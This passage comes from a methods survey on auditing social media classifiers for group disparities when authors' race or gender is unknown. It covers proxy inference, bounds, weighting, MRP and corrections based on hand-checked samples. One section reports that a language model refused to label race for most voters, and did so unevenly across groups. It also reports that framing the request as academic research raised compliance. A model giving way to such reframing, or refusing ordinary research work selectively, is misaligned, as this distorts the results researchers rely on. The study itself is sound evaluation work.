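Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also use the outcome to refine the race probabilities, but they learn how race, place and outcome are related from a separate sample of people for whom all three are known. This improved disparity estimates for home loans and voters, but few social media researchers have such a sample.

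### Reporting a range instead of a single number

The auditor's data don't show which column of the table applies. Kallus and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They consider an auditor with two datasets, one that has outcomes and proxies but no groups, and another, such as the census, that has proxies and groups but no outcomes. Unless very strong conditions hold, many different disparities fit both datasets equally well, however large the datasets are. They therefore calculate the smallest range that contains every disparity consistent with the data, both for the demographic parity gap and for gaps in true-positive and true-negative rates.

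Suppose the dialect example has 1,000 posts from each group. Of the 700 dialect posts, A wrote 600 and B wrote 100, and the platform removed 210. Of the 1,300 other posts, A wrote 400 and B wrote 900, and the platform removed 65. The auditor knows these totals but not who wrote the removed posts. A could have written all 275, which makes the removal rates 27.5% for A and 0% for B. Or B could have written 165 of them, made up of all 100 of its dialect posts and 65 of its others, which makes the rates 11% for A and 16.5% for B. A's true removal rate could therefore be anywhere from 27.5 percentage points higher than B's to 5.5 points lower.

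For the proxy that is right 80% of the time, the range runs from 30 points against A to 30 points against B, so it does not show whether either group is disadvantaged. With a proxy that is right 95% of the time, it runs from 19 points against A to 1 point against B, so equal treatment is still possible. At 99%, it narrows to between 7.8 and 11.8 points against A. Few proxies for race come near that accuracy, and no method in the previous subsection avoids this problem. BIRDiE gives a single number because it adds an assumption to the data.

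Kallus and colleagues call any single estimate from proxies alone "fundamentally spurious", which seems too strong when an auditor can defend the assumption behind the estimate. Publishing the estimate with the range of disparities possible without that assumption lets readers see how much the result depends on it.

*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to an auditor who can run the classifier. The auditor has one dataset with the classifier's inputs and another with the protected attribute, and the two share a variable such as occupation. Ramineni and colleagues list up to 10,000 populations that fit both datasets and calculate the disparity in each. Across 25,000 simulated audits, the true disparity always fell within the resulting range. For the difference between groups in the rate of favourable outcomes, which can only lie between −1 and 1,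 the range was 0.57 wide on average.

The average over all the listed populations was almost exactly right overall, but this was because the errors cancelled out. The errors had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so a single audit that reported the average could be far off. Even a wide range of possible values can be conclusive, though. On a dataset of American incomes, every possible ratio between the groups' rates of favourable outcomes was under 0.8, the threshold below which US employment regulators suspect discrimination.

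The method handles only three yes-or-no variables so far, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. A text classifier has far more inputs, so an auditor would have to reduce each post to something like its topic and region, losing most of the information the classifier uses.

With more than two groups, a proxy may also distinguish some of them much better than others. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) estimated income gaps between four racial categories without using recorded race, then checked the estimates against it. The proxy carried about thirty times as much information about one contrast between the groups as about another. For the contrast it captured best, the estimate was 0.034 ± 0.017, and the true value was 0.028. An audit that reports every pairwise gap with equal confidence does not show this difference in how well the proxy works.

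### A test on voters whose race is known

Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, measured the errors these methods make on real people. North Carolina's voter file records the race that voters report, along with their name, address, party and age. Pipal and colleagues sampled 19,998 voters (5,000 White, 5,000 Black, 5,000 Hispanic, 2,998 Asian and 2,000 who gave another answer), hid their reported race and had ten tools infer it.

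The table shows results for six of the tools on the 17,998 voters in the four main categories. The WRU program implements BISG, and pyethnicity is a neural network trained on voter files. The language models saw only the voter's full name and country.

| | Voters labelled | Correct among those labelled | Correct among all voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRU, surname only | 99.9% | 63.5% | 63.4% |
| WRU, surname and census tract | 99.6% | 74.1% | 73.8% |
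| pyethnicity | 100% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.7% | 78.6% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | 89.3% | 45.1% |

Claude Haiku appears the most accurate only if the voters it left unlabelled are ignored. It refused or answered "Unknown" for 75% of Black voters and 67.5% of White voters, but only 18.2% of Hispanic voters. Most of the names it did label were easy. On the voters that both Haiku and pyethnicity labelled, pyethnicity was slightly more accurate (90.0% against 89.3%). When Pipal and colleagues restricted pyethnicity to the half of voters it was most confident about, its accuracy was 94.1%.

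Rewording the request changed which names Haiku labelled, so two researchers who word it differently would study different people. In a trial with 200 names, describing the task as academic research raised the share of names it labelled from 50% to 82%, but accuracy fell from 80% to 61%. When asked for "ethnic or cultural background" instead of race, it declined to label 99% of the names.

Pipal and colleagues then used the inferred labels to estimate three quantities whose true values they knew: the Black share of the sample, the gap between Black and White voters in registration as Democrats, and the gap in average age.

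| | Black share | Registration gap (points) | Age gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 25% | 52.9 | 4.3 |
| Labels from WRU, surname only | 5.5% | 19.5 | 1.2 |
| Labels from WRU, surname and tract | 22.7% | 28.9 | 1.6 |
| Labels from pyethnicity | 22.2% | 27.2 | 3.8 |
| Labels from Claude Haiku | 9.7% | 33.8 | 10.3 |
| Weighting by WRU, surname and tract | 22.5% | 22.2 | 1.0 |
| BIRDiE with WRU, surname and county | 22.3% | 54.1 | 4.9 |

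Every tool's labels understated the registration gap, by 36% to 65%. Weighting by probability understated it by 58% to 81%, as the error formula predicts when people with the same surname and place but different races vote differently. BIRDiE's estimate was off by 1.2 points. Surname-only WRU gave the least accurate estimate of the Black share because it labelled 82% of Black voters as White.

Using Haiku's race labels more than doubled the estimated age gap, adding 6.0 years, of which selective refusal accounted for 4.4. Pipal and colleagues could separate this error exactly from the error caused by wrong labels by recalculating the gap using the true race of only the voters Haiku had labelled. The difference between that gap and the true gap for the whole sample is the error from selection, and the remaining 1.6 years come from wrong labels.

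The Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" were 55.0 years old on average, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters, so the ones it labelled were younger than Black voters overall. This may be because distinctive first names are more common among younger people, though the study couldn't establish this. Weighting the labelled voters to match the original proportions of each race would not correct the age difference, because the selection happened within each race.

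An audit of removals could go wrong the same way. If a model labels only authors whose race is obvious from how they present themselves, and moderators treat those authors more harshly, the audit will exaggerate the disparity even if every label is correct.

Filling in Haiku's missing labels with pyethnicity's brought the age gap to within 0.1 years of the truth, but made the registration gap 26 points too small, which was worse than with Haiku alone. Combining the language models' answers with the BISG probabilities raised the accuracy of individual labels from 74.1% to between 77.9% and 79.4%. Feeding the combined probabilities to BIRDiE did not improve its estimates, probably because the language models and BISG both use the surname, so combining them counts that evidence twice.

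BIRDiE had favourable conditions here. Pipal and colleagues found no sign that, within a race and county, voters with more typically Black surnames differed in party or age, which is close to what the method assumes. The registration gap was also 53 points, so BIRDiE's error hardly matters beside it. The 95% interval for that error ran from overstating the gap by 4.1 points to understating it by 1.3. If a platform removed 5% of one group's posts and 3% of another's, an error of that size could hide the disparity or double it. The study also covers one state and two outcomes, neither of which was a decision that someone made about the voters.

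Pipal and colleagues found a warning sign that researchers can check without knowing anyone's race. They fitted BIRDiE with three ways of handling differences between counties. With surnames alone, the three estimates spanned 14.9 points and the worst was off by 12.0 points. With surname and census tract, they spanned 4.3 points and the worst was off by 2.3. Disagreement is a reason to distrust the estimates, although they can also agree and all be wrong.

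### When handles are not real names

North Carolina's voter file lists legal names and home addresses, whereas a Reddit user is identified by a handle. BISG and BIRDiE both depend on surnames, so neither can be used when only a handle is available. Some dataset publishers also replace handles with pseudonyms, as in the Canadian election dataset in section 1, which removes even the names that users did reveal.

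Keeping only the accounts with a plausible full name causes selection like Haiku's. Suppose that 30% of group A's authors and 60% of group B's use their real names, that all authors post equally often, and that the platform removes 5% of posts by people who use real names and 15% of posts by people who don't, whatever their group. The platform then removes 12% of A's posts and 9% of B's. But it removes 5% of posts by authors with real names in both groups, so an auditor who kept only those authors would find no disparity, even after labelling every one of them correctly.

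Tools built on American records also work less well elsewhere. The program rethnicity, trained on US voter files, correctly classified the race of 73.7% of the North Carolina voters but only 55.8% of an international sample of political scientists, whose race a research assistant had coded from public profiles. Of 10,000 Chinese given names in Latin letters, many used by both men and women, Claude Haiku assigned a gender to 8.2% and Gemini to 28.4%. The service Genderize.io labelled 79.3% of them and matched the more common gender for 70.4% of those. Pipal and colleagues know of no tested counterpart to BIRDiE for gender or for people outside the United States.

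Language models often label an author even when they have little evidence. Alizadeh and colleagues found that the models they tested answered even for suspended accounts, where only the name and picture were visible. A dataset with an inferred race for every author may therefore look complete while many of the labels are close to guesses. Researchers can let the model answer "unknown", as Yang and colleagues did, and report how often it does so for each kind of account.

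Researchers also have to decide whether to infer authors' groups at all. People who use pseudonyms may be hiding the very characteristics a researcher wants to infer, and Alizadeh and colleagues note that European data protection law sets strict conditions on this kind of profiling.

An auditor of a pseudonymous platform can measure how it treats a dialect or language without inferring anything about who wrote the posts, because the dialect or language is visible in the text. To turn that result into a gap between groups of authors, the auditor also needs to know how common the dialect is in each group's posts on that platform and whether the platform treats the groups alike when they write the same way. A survey of users could supply the first piece of information, but the second requires posts whose authors' groups are known.

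## Correcting estimates by weighting and by hand-checked samples

When a dataset records authors' characteristics, or a researcher can infer them well enough, weighting can correct for groups that post disproportionately often or rarely. It can't correct for anything the dataset leaves out or for a classifier's mistakes. To correct those mistakes, researchers need a random sample of posts that people have checked by hand.

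### Post-stratification, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate how many adults support a policy, using one opinion from each of 1,000 people who posted about it. Post-stratification does this in three steps.

1. Divide the posters into groups whose sizes in the target population are available from a source such as a census.
2. Give everyone in a group the same weight, which is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.
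3. Average the opinions using those weights.

| | Share of sample | Share of population | Weight | Support among posters | True support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 70% | 60% |
| Old | 20% | 60% | 3 | 30% | 25% |

The raw average is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. The weighted average is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%. The true figure, which the researcher cannot see, is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 25% = 39%. Weighting by age removes 16 of the 23 points of error. The other 7 points remain because supporters were more likely to post than opponents of the same age, and the dataset has no variable that explains why. In terms of Meng's identity (section 2), weighting removes only the part of the correlation between opinion and inclusion that the recorded variables account for.

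Weighting may remove little of the bias. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age, the variables Korean pollsters normally use, barely reduced the bias. The benefit depended on how well those variables explained the vote.

Weighting also makes an estimate less precise, because some people then count more than others, as prolific posters do in an average over posts (section 2). The effective sample size is (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², where *w* is each person's weight. In the example, weighting by age reduces it from 1,000 to 1,000² / 2,000, or 500, and the estimate is still 7 points out.

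Researchers often know a population's age mix and education mix but not how many people have each combination of the two. They can then use raking, which adjusts the weights to match the ages, then the education levels, and repeats both steps until the weights barely change. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) raked a sample of X users to match Pew's figures for the platform. A raked sample can still get the combinations wrong, for example by having too few older people without degrees.

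### Which population to weight to

That study weighted its sample to match X's users because its question was about them. Weighting the same people to match all American adults would have answered a different question, possibly badly. For example, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) explains that raking its survey of 1,999 AI assistant users to match the general population would add bias by making them resemble people who don't use AI.

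Weighting to a badly chosen target population can make an estimate worse than leaving it unweighted. *Weight a Minute* (2025) estimated a treatment's effect from trial participants who were younger and healthier than the patients of interest. For several such populations, the weighted estimate was further from the truth than the unweighted one.

The target also depends on whether the claim is about posts or people. A random sample of posts overrepresents people who post often. To study accounts instead, *Friends as Sensors* (2026) started with 4.3 million eligible English-language accounts on X and drew 10,000, with probability inversely proportional to each account's average number of tweets a day. An account that tweeted ten times as often as another was a tenth as likely to be drawn, which roughly offset its overrepresentation. The method needs no demographic information, only each account's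 age and lifetime tweet count. But it misses people who never post, and because it uses a lifetime average, it underestimates the activity of people who have recently become very active.

### Weighting with inferred demographics

Most platforms don't report their users' ages, so researchers have tried weighting by inferred ages. In *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data*, Wang, Hale and colleagues (2019) trained a model to infer age, gender and whether an account belongs to an organisation. The model uses the name, handle, biography and picture on a Twitter profile, and works in 32 languages. They applied it to 3.2 million users in small administrative regions across 30 European countries.

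They then estimated each group's inclusion probability, the share of its members who are on Twitter. If 10% of a region's young people and 2% of its older people have accounts, each young user represents 10 people and each older user represents 50. A region with 1,000 young users and 200 older ones would have 20,000 inhabitants. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from each region's population in the 2011 census, using regression to find the inclusion probabilities that best reproduced it. They tested the result by predicting the populations of regions they had left out.

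| Information the model used | Average error in predicted population |
|---|---|
| Number of Twitter users only | 88% |
| Users by inferred age and gender | 54% |
| The same, plus census counts by age and gender | 33% |

The last model also used logarithms of the counts, and Wang and colleagues say they can't separate the benefit of this change from that of the extra census data. When they left out every region of a country, the error was 81%, so a researcher can't simply apply one country's weights to another.

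Weighting did improve the estimates of each region's population. Age and gender should help to predict population, since the regression only has to learn how many people each user represents. Using the same weights to estimate opinion assumes that Twitter users think like other people of their age and gender, which the study did not test. The model also inferred many ages incorrectly. On profiles that people had labelled, its average F1 score was 0.43 across four age bands, compared with 0.92 for gender.

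Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, tested weighting on a task closer to what researchers usually want to do. They used 1.6 billion tweets by 6 million users in 2,041 US counties to predict each county's heart disease deaths, suicides, life satisfaction and share of adults in poor or fair health. They inferred users' age, gender, income and education from their language, weighted the users to match their county's census figures, and averaged their word use. They then used regression to predict the four outcomes from the weighted averages.

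Standard weighting usually made the predictions worse. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual values, averaged over the four outcomes. Without weighting, the average correlation was 0.640.

| Weighted by | Standard weighting | After correcting the inferred distributions | After also merging small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.487 | 0.587 | 0.624 |
| Gender | 0.641 | 0.639 | 0.639 |
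| Income | 0.599 | 0.625 | 0.674 |
| Education | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| All four, by raking | 0.541 | 0.588 | 0.634 |

Giorgi and colleagues blame two problems. First, models that infer age or income tend to guess too close to the average of their training data. The estimated median age of users in a typical county was 22, whereas Pew's surveys imply about 29 for Twitter users. Because so few users were classed as older, each of those users received a very large weight. Second, some counties had only 100 users, spread over as many as 11 age bands or 10 income bands, so a single user could represent a tenth of the county.

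Their three changes make the weights less extreme. They stretched the inferred values until the national distribution matched Pew's figures for Twitter. They merged neighbouring bands until each had a minimum number of users, and a minimum of 50 worked well. They also added a few imaginary users to each county, in census proportions. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a county but only one of its 100 Twitter users. That user's weight is 0.10 / 0.01 = 10. Adding 10 imaginary users, one of them from this group, raises the group's share of the sample to 2 in 110 and lowers the weight to 5.5.

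With all three changes and weighting by income and education, the average correlation rose from 0.640 to 0.676. Giorgi and colleagues report this as an average increase of 17.8% in the variation the model explained. That average is high largely because of life satisfaction, for which the explained variation rose by 53% from a low starting point. The increases for the other three outcomes were between 4% and 9%. The team also chose the settings that scored best on these same four outcomes, so the gain on a new outcome would probably be smaller.

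Standard weighting may have done so little here partly because the regression was already trained on counties with known outcomes. If Twitter users are younger than their neighbours everywhere, a model trained on those outcomes can adjust for this without weights. A researcher who has no true outcomes to train on can't make this adjustment, and also can't tell whether weighting has improved the estimate or made it worse, as standard weighting by age did here.

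### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Merging small groups loses detail. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) keeps the detail by using data from similar groups to inform the estimates for small ones. The researcher fits a model that predicts the outcome from characteristics such as age, education and region, estimates the outcome for every combination of them, and then averages the estimates, weighting each by that combination's share of the population.

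The model pulls each group's estimate towards the average for similar groups, and does so more strongly when the sample has few people from that group. Suppose a sample includes four older women without degrees from one region, and all four support a policy that about half of similar people elsewhere support. The model might put the group's support at 60% instead of 100%. If the sample had included 400 such women and all of them supported the policy, the estimate would stay close to 100%.

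MRP is most useful when there are many small groups, the recorded variables predict the outcome well, and the researcher knows the size of every group. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used MRP to estimate the share of web pages containing AI-written text. Conditions were favourable because the researchers had drawn the sample themselves and knew or could estimate how many pages each group contained. Their choice of weights determined which question they answered. Weighting by the number of pages, for instance, gives the share of pages that contain AI text, which may differ greatly from AI text's share of what people read.

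Social media samples are harder to correct because the users select themselves. In *PoSSUM*, Cerina (2025) used multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) to estimate voting intentions in the 2024 US presidential election from about 1,050 X users. He found half of them through searches for the candidates and half through trending topics, to avoid a sample made up entirely of people who discuss politics. He used GPT-4o to infer each user's age, sex, race, income, 2020 vote and voting intention from their profile and recent posts. The MRP model then adjusted the sample to match the electorate, including how each state had voted in 2020.

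The final poll picked the winner in 50 of 51 contests, missing only Nevada, but repeating the 2020 result would have got 45 right, since only six states changed hands. Its estimates of the winning margin were typically off by about 7 points, and by about 3 points in the seven swing states, similar to an average pollster. Its 90% intervals contained only 61% of the actual margins. Cerina attributes much of the error to the model pulling one-sided states too far towards the average. The poll also underestimated the shift of Hispanic voters towards the Republicans by 17.8 points.

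MRP does not remove bias within groups. In the example of young and old posters, where both groups are large, it would give almost the same estimate as ordinary post-stratification, 46%, and would also be wrong by about 7 points.

### Correcting a classifier with a hand-checked sample

The methods so far correct for who is in the dataset. If a classifier decided what each post says, its mistakes remain in the estimate however well the researcher has weighted the authors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) describe a correction in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The researcher runs the classifier on every post, has people label a random sample of the same posts, and uses the sample to measure how far the classifier overstates or understates the total:

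corrected estimate = share flagged among all posts − (share flagged in the sample − true share in the sample)

Suppose a classifier flags 6% of a million posts as hateful. In a random sample of 2,000 of these posts, it flags 5.5%, but annotators find that only 1% are hateful. The classifier overstates hate by 4.5 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the posts is 6% − 4.5% = 1.5%.

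The margin of error depends on how often the classifier disagrees with the annotators. If it caught 16 of the 20 hateful posts in the sample and wrongly flagged 94 others, it disagreed with them on 98 posts.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 6% | 0.05 |
| Hand labels alone | 1% | 0.44 |
| Full correction | 1.5% | 0.95 |
| Partial correction | 1.07% | 0.41 |

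The classifier's estimate alone has a tiny margin of error but is badly wrong. The full correction is valid but less precise than using the hand labels alone, because there are far more false alarms than hateful posts and the sample measures their number imprecisely. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by automatically choosing how much to rely on the classifier. In this example, the best setting gives the classifier 14% of its full influence, which improves only slightly on the hand labels. If the classifier had caught 18 of the 20 hateful posts with only four false alarms, the full correction's margin would be 0.24 points, and matching that with hand labels alone would take more than three times as many labels.

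The hand-checked posts must be a random sample of the posts the estimate covers, so 2,000 posts from a keyword search would not be suitable. The classifier's predictions must also be independent of the data being analysed, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains. If the developer trained the classifier on the hand-checked posts, it will make fewer mistakes on them than on other posts, and the correction will be too small.

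Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed a closely related method, design-based supervised learning, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. It replaces each post's label with

corrected label = prediction + (hand label − prediction) / *π*

for posts that people checked, where *π* is the chance that the researcher selected the post for checking. Unchecked posts keep their prediction. If a post had a 1% chance of selection, a prediction of 0.3 and a hand label of 1, its corrected label is 0.3 + 0.7 / 0.01 = 70.3. That is absurd for a single post, but the post stands in for a hundred others like it, and the average over all posts is right. The researcher can then run a regression on the corrected labels, for example to compare the rate of hate speech between groups of authors. Because *π* can vary, they can also check more posts from a small group, provided that every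 post has some chance of selection and they know what it is.

In one of Egami and colleagues' tests, a language model sorted hate speech into six categories and was right only 36% of the time. Treating its labels as correct gave estimates of each category's share that were off by 9.8 points on average. Correcting the estimates with 100 hand labels reduced this bias to 0.1 points, but the typical error of a single estimate was still 3.6 points, compared with 3.7 from the 100 hand labels alone. The correction helped more when the model was more accurate. On a misinformation task where the model was 78% accurate, it reduced the typical error from 5.0 points with hand labels alone to 4.3.

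### How many labels, and whose

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two corrections on four datasets with four models. On average, both came closer than hand labels alone to the result of labelling everything by hand. The design-based method was usually better, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than hand labels alone, and the researchers could not explain why. Both methods were unstable with fewer than 200 hand labels. For Egami and colleagues, 100 were enough, but they were estimating a single share, which is a simpler task than this study's regressions with four variables.

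A larger test by Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), had less encouraging results. It repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the resulting labels. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels. This standard is strict because it counts a result as wrong if it moves from just significant to just not significant, and such borderline cases had the highest error rates. Models have improved since, but in this study a model's accuracy on the task explained only a small part of the risk of a wrong conclusion.

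The corrections brought false positives down to the expected level, but they also raised the share of real effects that were missed by up to 60 percentage points. I don't think this is a flaw in the corrections, since a hundred hand labels often contain too little information to establish a small effect, and the uncorrected analysis only hides this. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers who mainly want to avoid false discoveries use the human labels alone.

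All these methods treat the hand labels as correct. If annotators mistake harmless posts in African American English for abuse (section 5), the corrected estimate will include their mistake, and its margin of error will still look valid. Nakamura (2025), in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, proposes a method that can allow for some annotator errors when several people label each post, but only if the errors are non-differential, meaning unrelated to the variables under study. It can't correct mistakes that fall mainly on one group's dialect, which are the most serious kind for a fairness audit. An auditor can reduce these mistakes beforehand by choosing annotators who know the dialect.

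### Checking the posts that matter most

When violations are rare, a simple random sample consists mostly of harmless posts. Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, avoids this by oversampling posts that are likely to break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run daily for more than a year and estimates the share of views that go to violating content. A post's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. A language model labels the selected posts, and the system weights each one by the inverse of its chance of selection to correct for the oversampling.

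The risk score is used only to choose which posts to examine, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. In production, using the score made violating posts 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. Relying on it too heavily makes the estimate less precise, because a few violating posts with low scores then get very large weights. In a simulation, moderate use of the score narrowed the margin of error by 46%, but the most extreme setting made it almost three times as wide as the moderate one.

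Label errors are a bigger threat. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the language model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of what it flags is harmless. If *f* is the false-positive rate and *r* the true-positive rate, the standard correction is

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

With *f* = 0.1%, *r* = 90% and a measured prevalence of 0.19%, the corrected prevalence is 0.1%. But *f* is hard to measure precisely. Checking 10,000 harmless posts would produce about ten false positives and a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points, so the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.17%. Dobi and colleagues have people check a random part of the same sample to estimate the error rates, but they normally publish the uncorrected figure internally and correct it only when false positives become a noticeable share of it. That is reasonable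 for spotting changes from week to week, but less so for stating how much harmful content people see.

Outside researchers cannot fully copy this design because they lack the view counts and the complete list of posts. They can still use a classifier's score to choose which posts in their own dataset to check, as long as they record each post's chance of selection.

### How strong a missing variable would have to be

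Neither weights nor hand labels help with a variable that nobody recorded. A sensitivity analysis asks how strong its effect would have to be to change the conclusion. In the policy example, the weighted estimate of 46% suggests that most people oppose the policy. Let *r* be how likely supporters are to post, relative to opponents of the same age. If a share *s* of an age group's posters support the policy, then

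true support = *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*))

Applying this to both age groups and weighting by age gives the following.

| Supporters' chance of posting, relative to opponents of the same age | Support in the population |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 61% |
| 0.83 times as likely | 50% |
| Equally likely | 46% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 38% |
| Twice as likely | 32% |

The conclusion that support is below 50% fails if opponents are about 1.2 times as likely to post as supporters. Suppose the missing variable is interest in politics, and 30% of supporters are interested. If interested people are twice as likely to post as others, 57% of opponents would have to be interested to bring true support up to 50%. If they are five times as likely to post, 42% would have to be. In general, a missing variable can overturn the result only if it multiplies the chance of posting by at least 1.2 and is at least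 1.2 times as common among opponents as among supporters.

Differences in posting behaviour between recorded groups can be much larger than a factor of 1.2. In the 2025 Pew survey described in section 2, men were 2.5 times as likely as women to visit X daily. The researcher should therefore not claim that most people oppose the policy. The claim that fewer than two-thirds support it is much safer, since it holds even if opponents are twice as likely to post.

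The same reasoning applies to a fairness audit. Section 1 showed that posts missed by a keyword filter could account for the invented classifier's higher false-positive rate on group B. The two groups' rates become equal when the filter has missed 160 harmless posts by group B, as many as it kept. The disparity therefore remains unless the filter missed at least half of group B's harmless posts while treating group A's normally. The calculation doesn't show whether this happened, but an auditor can investigate by searching for posts by known members of group B without the keywords.

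### When to fill in missing values

Some datasets record a variable for only some of their authors. Researchers may impute the rest, which works if the values are missing at random (MAR). Suppose people in cities state their ages more often than people in the countryside, but within each place, age does not affect whether someone states it. A researcher can then fill in each missing age by drawing from the stated ages in the same place. The result has the right age mix and keeps authors whom the researcher would otherwise have to drop.

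Imputation misleads when the values are missing not at random (MNAR). Suppose a city has 600 young users and 300 older ones, and 60% of the young but only 30% of the old state their age. The stated ages are then 360 young and 90 old, or 80% young. Imputing the other 450 in the same proportion gives an estimate of 80% young for all the city's users, but the true figure is 67%. This estimate is no better than one from the stated ages alone, and the problem is harder to notice because the completed dataset has no gaps.

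Imputing group labels can also shrink a disparity, as wrong labels from a proxy do (section 7). In that section's example of two equal groups with removal rates of 20% and 10%, filling in half of the labels at random would cut the gap from 10 points to 5. Including removal as a variable in the imputation model avoids this, but the imputed labels then add no information beyond the recorded half unless other variables help predict the group.

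Language models can err in the opposite direction. Cerina warns that a model filling in people's views may rely on stereotypes and so exaggerate how closely opinions follow demographics. If it guesses that a user is conservative because he is old and lives in the countryside, old people in the countryside will appear conservative in the completed data, whether or not they are. Cerina limited the effect by making his statistical model favour modest differences between groups, though he says this only partly corrects the problem.

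Imputed values are also less certain than recorded ones, and an analysis that treats them alike will produce margins of error that are too narrow. Multiple imputation widens them by filling in the gaps several times with different random draws, repeating the analysis on each version, and adding the variation between the results to the margin of error. This accounts for the uncertainty in the draws but not for a wrong assumption about why the values are missing, so researchers still need a sensitivity analysis. For the city users, they could repeat the imputation assuming that young people are one, two or three times as likely as older people to state their age, and report how much the conclusion changes.

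## Choosing and reporting a remedy when group labels are incomplete

Weights and hand-checked samples improve an estimate but do not change the classifier. If the classifier wrongly flags one group's posts more often than another's, its developer will want to change it, but most methods for doing so need a group label for each author in the training data. A developer without these labels has four options.

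| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask users | People describe themselves | Many decline, and those who answer may differ from the rest |
| Link posts to a survey | Reliable labels, along with other covariates | Small and expensive samples |
| Infer labels | Cheap, and covers almost every account | Some labels are wrong, and people have no say in them |
| Train without labels | Needs no sensitive data | The developer cannot tell which groups benefited |

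Linking posts to a survey leaves few people to study. *Mitigating demographic bias of machine learning models on social media* (Wang and Singh, 2023) used two national surveys whose respondents could agree to link their answers to their Twitter accounts. Of 2,563 people in a survey on gun ownership, 661 agreed, and 541 remained after the researchers removed those with too few tweets or missing answers. Of 9,544 people in a survey on Covid-19 vaccination, 689 agreed and 473 remained. Many respondents probably had no Twitter account, so these figures are not refusal rates. Only 63 of the 541 were women who owned guns, and a true-positive rate based on 63 people can have a margin of error of 12 percentage points.

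### Arguments for and against collecting sensitive data

An auditor without group labels cannot tell which groups a system fails, and hiding the attribute from the system does not make the system neutral (section 5). Andrus and Villeneuve note, for example, that the CDC asked for the race of everyone treated for Covid-19 symptoms, but state and local records often left it out. These gaps obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were until the data improved.

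The same records can harm the people in them. Andrus and Villeneuve note that companies can use demographic data to discriminate, governments can demand it, and removing names does not always prevent identification. Fear of exposure also changes what people disclose. Many users of the dating app Grindr stopped sharing their HIV status after learning that the company had passed it to analytics firms. In Rubin's terms, data lost this way are missing not at random (MNAR), and the people whom exposure would harm most are the most likely to be missing from an audit.

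Inferring group labels avoids the awkwardness of asking people for them, but it gives people an identity they did not choose. Systems that infer gender often misclassify transgender and non-binary people because they treat gender as something visible. Methods built on census tables, such as BISG, cannot distinguish groups that the census combines.

Whether self-description is the right label depends on what the audit measures. A moderator who treats Black authors more harshly is reacting to who seems to be Black, so an audit based only on self-described race could miss some of the discrimination. An audit of whether a feed represents its users fairly should use their own descriptions. In *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, a guide from the US civil liberties organisation Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2024) advises practitioners to state clearly whether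 a characteristic is perceived or actual.

Much of the risk comes from labelling everyone, which an audit does not require. A few thousand volunteers may be enough to compare error rates between large groups. A company that sets a separate cut-off for each group, however, needs a label for every author it judges. Bogen also suggests measuring a surrogate characteristic, such as the postcode where someone wrote a post, without drawing conclusions about any individual.

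For data that an organisation collects, Bogen lists safeguards such as pseudonyms, early deletion, a separate team to oversee compliance, and differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random noise. In a simple version, each user's phone reports their true group 80% of the time and the other group 20% of the time. Nobody can be sure that a given answer is true, but the auditor knows the error rate and can correct for it, as with the 80% proxy in section 7. With two equal groups, the correction multiplies the margin of error by 1.67, so the audit needs about 2.8 times as many people to keep the same margin. The noise is random, so unlike a surname or dialect, it cannot be related to how the platform treats someone.

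### What European law allows

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bars organisations from processing data that reveal someone's ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, or that concern their health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, information that the person has clearly made public, and a substantial public interest set out in law. Because the article covers data "revealing" a person's origin, it can apply to inferred ethnicity as well as stated ethnicity. Article 9 does not list sex or age, so the GDPR's ordinary rules apply to them.

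The EU's AI Act used to provide a public-interest exception only for companies that supply high-risk AI systems, a category that includes hiring tools but not ordinary content moderation. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that provision with a new Article 4a. It extends the exception to providers and deployers (the organisations that supply AI systems and those that use them) of other AI systems. They may process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that are likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Six conditions apply:

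- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
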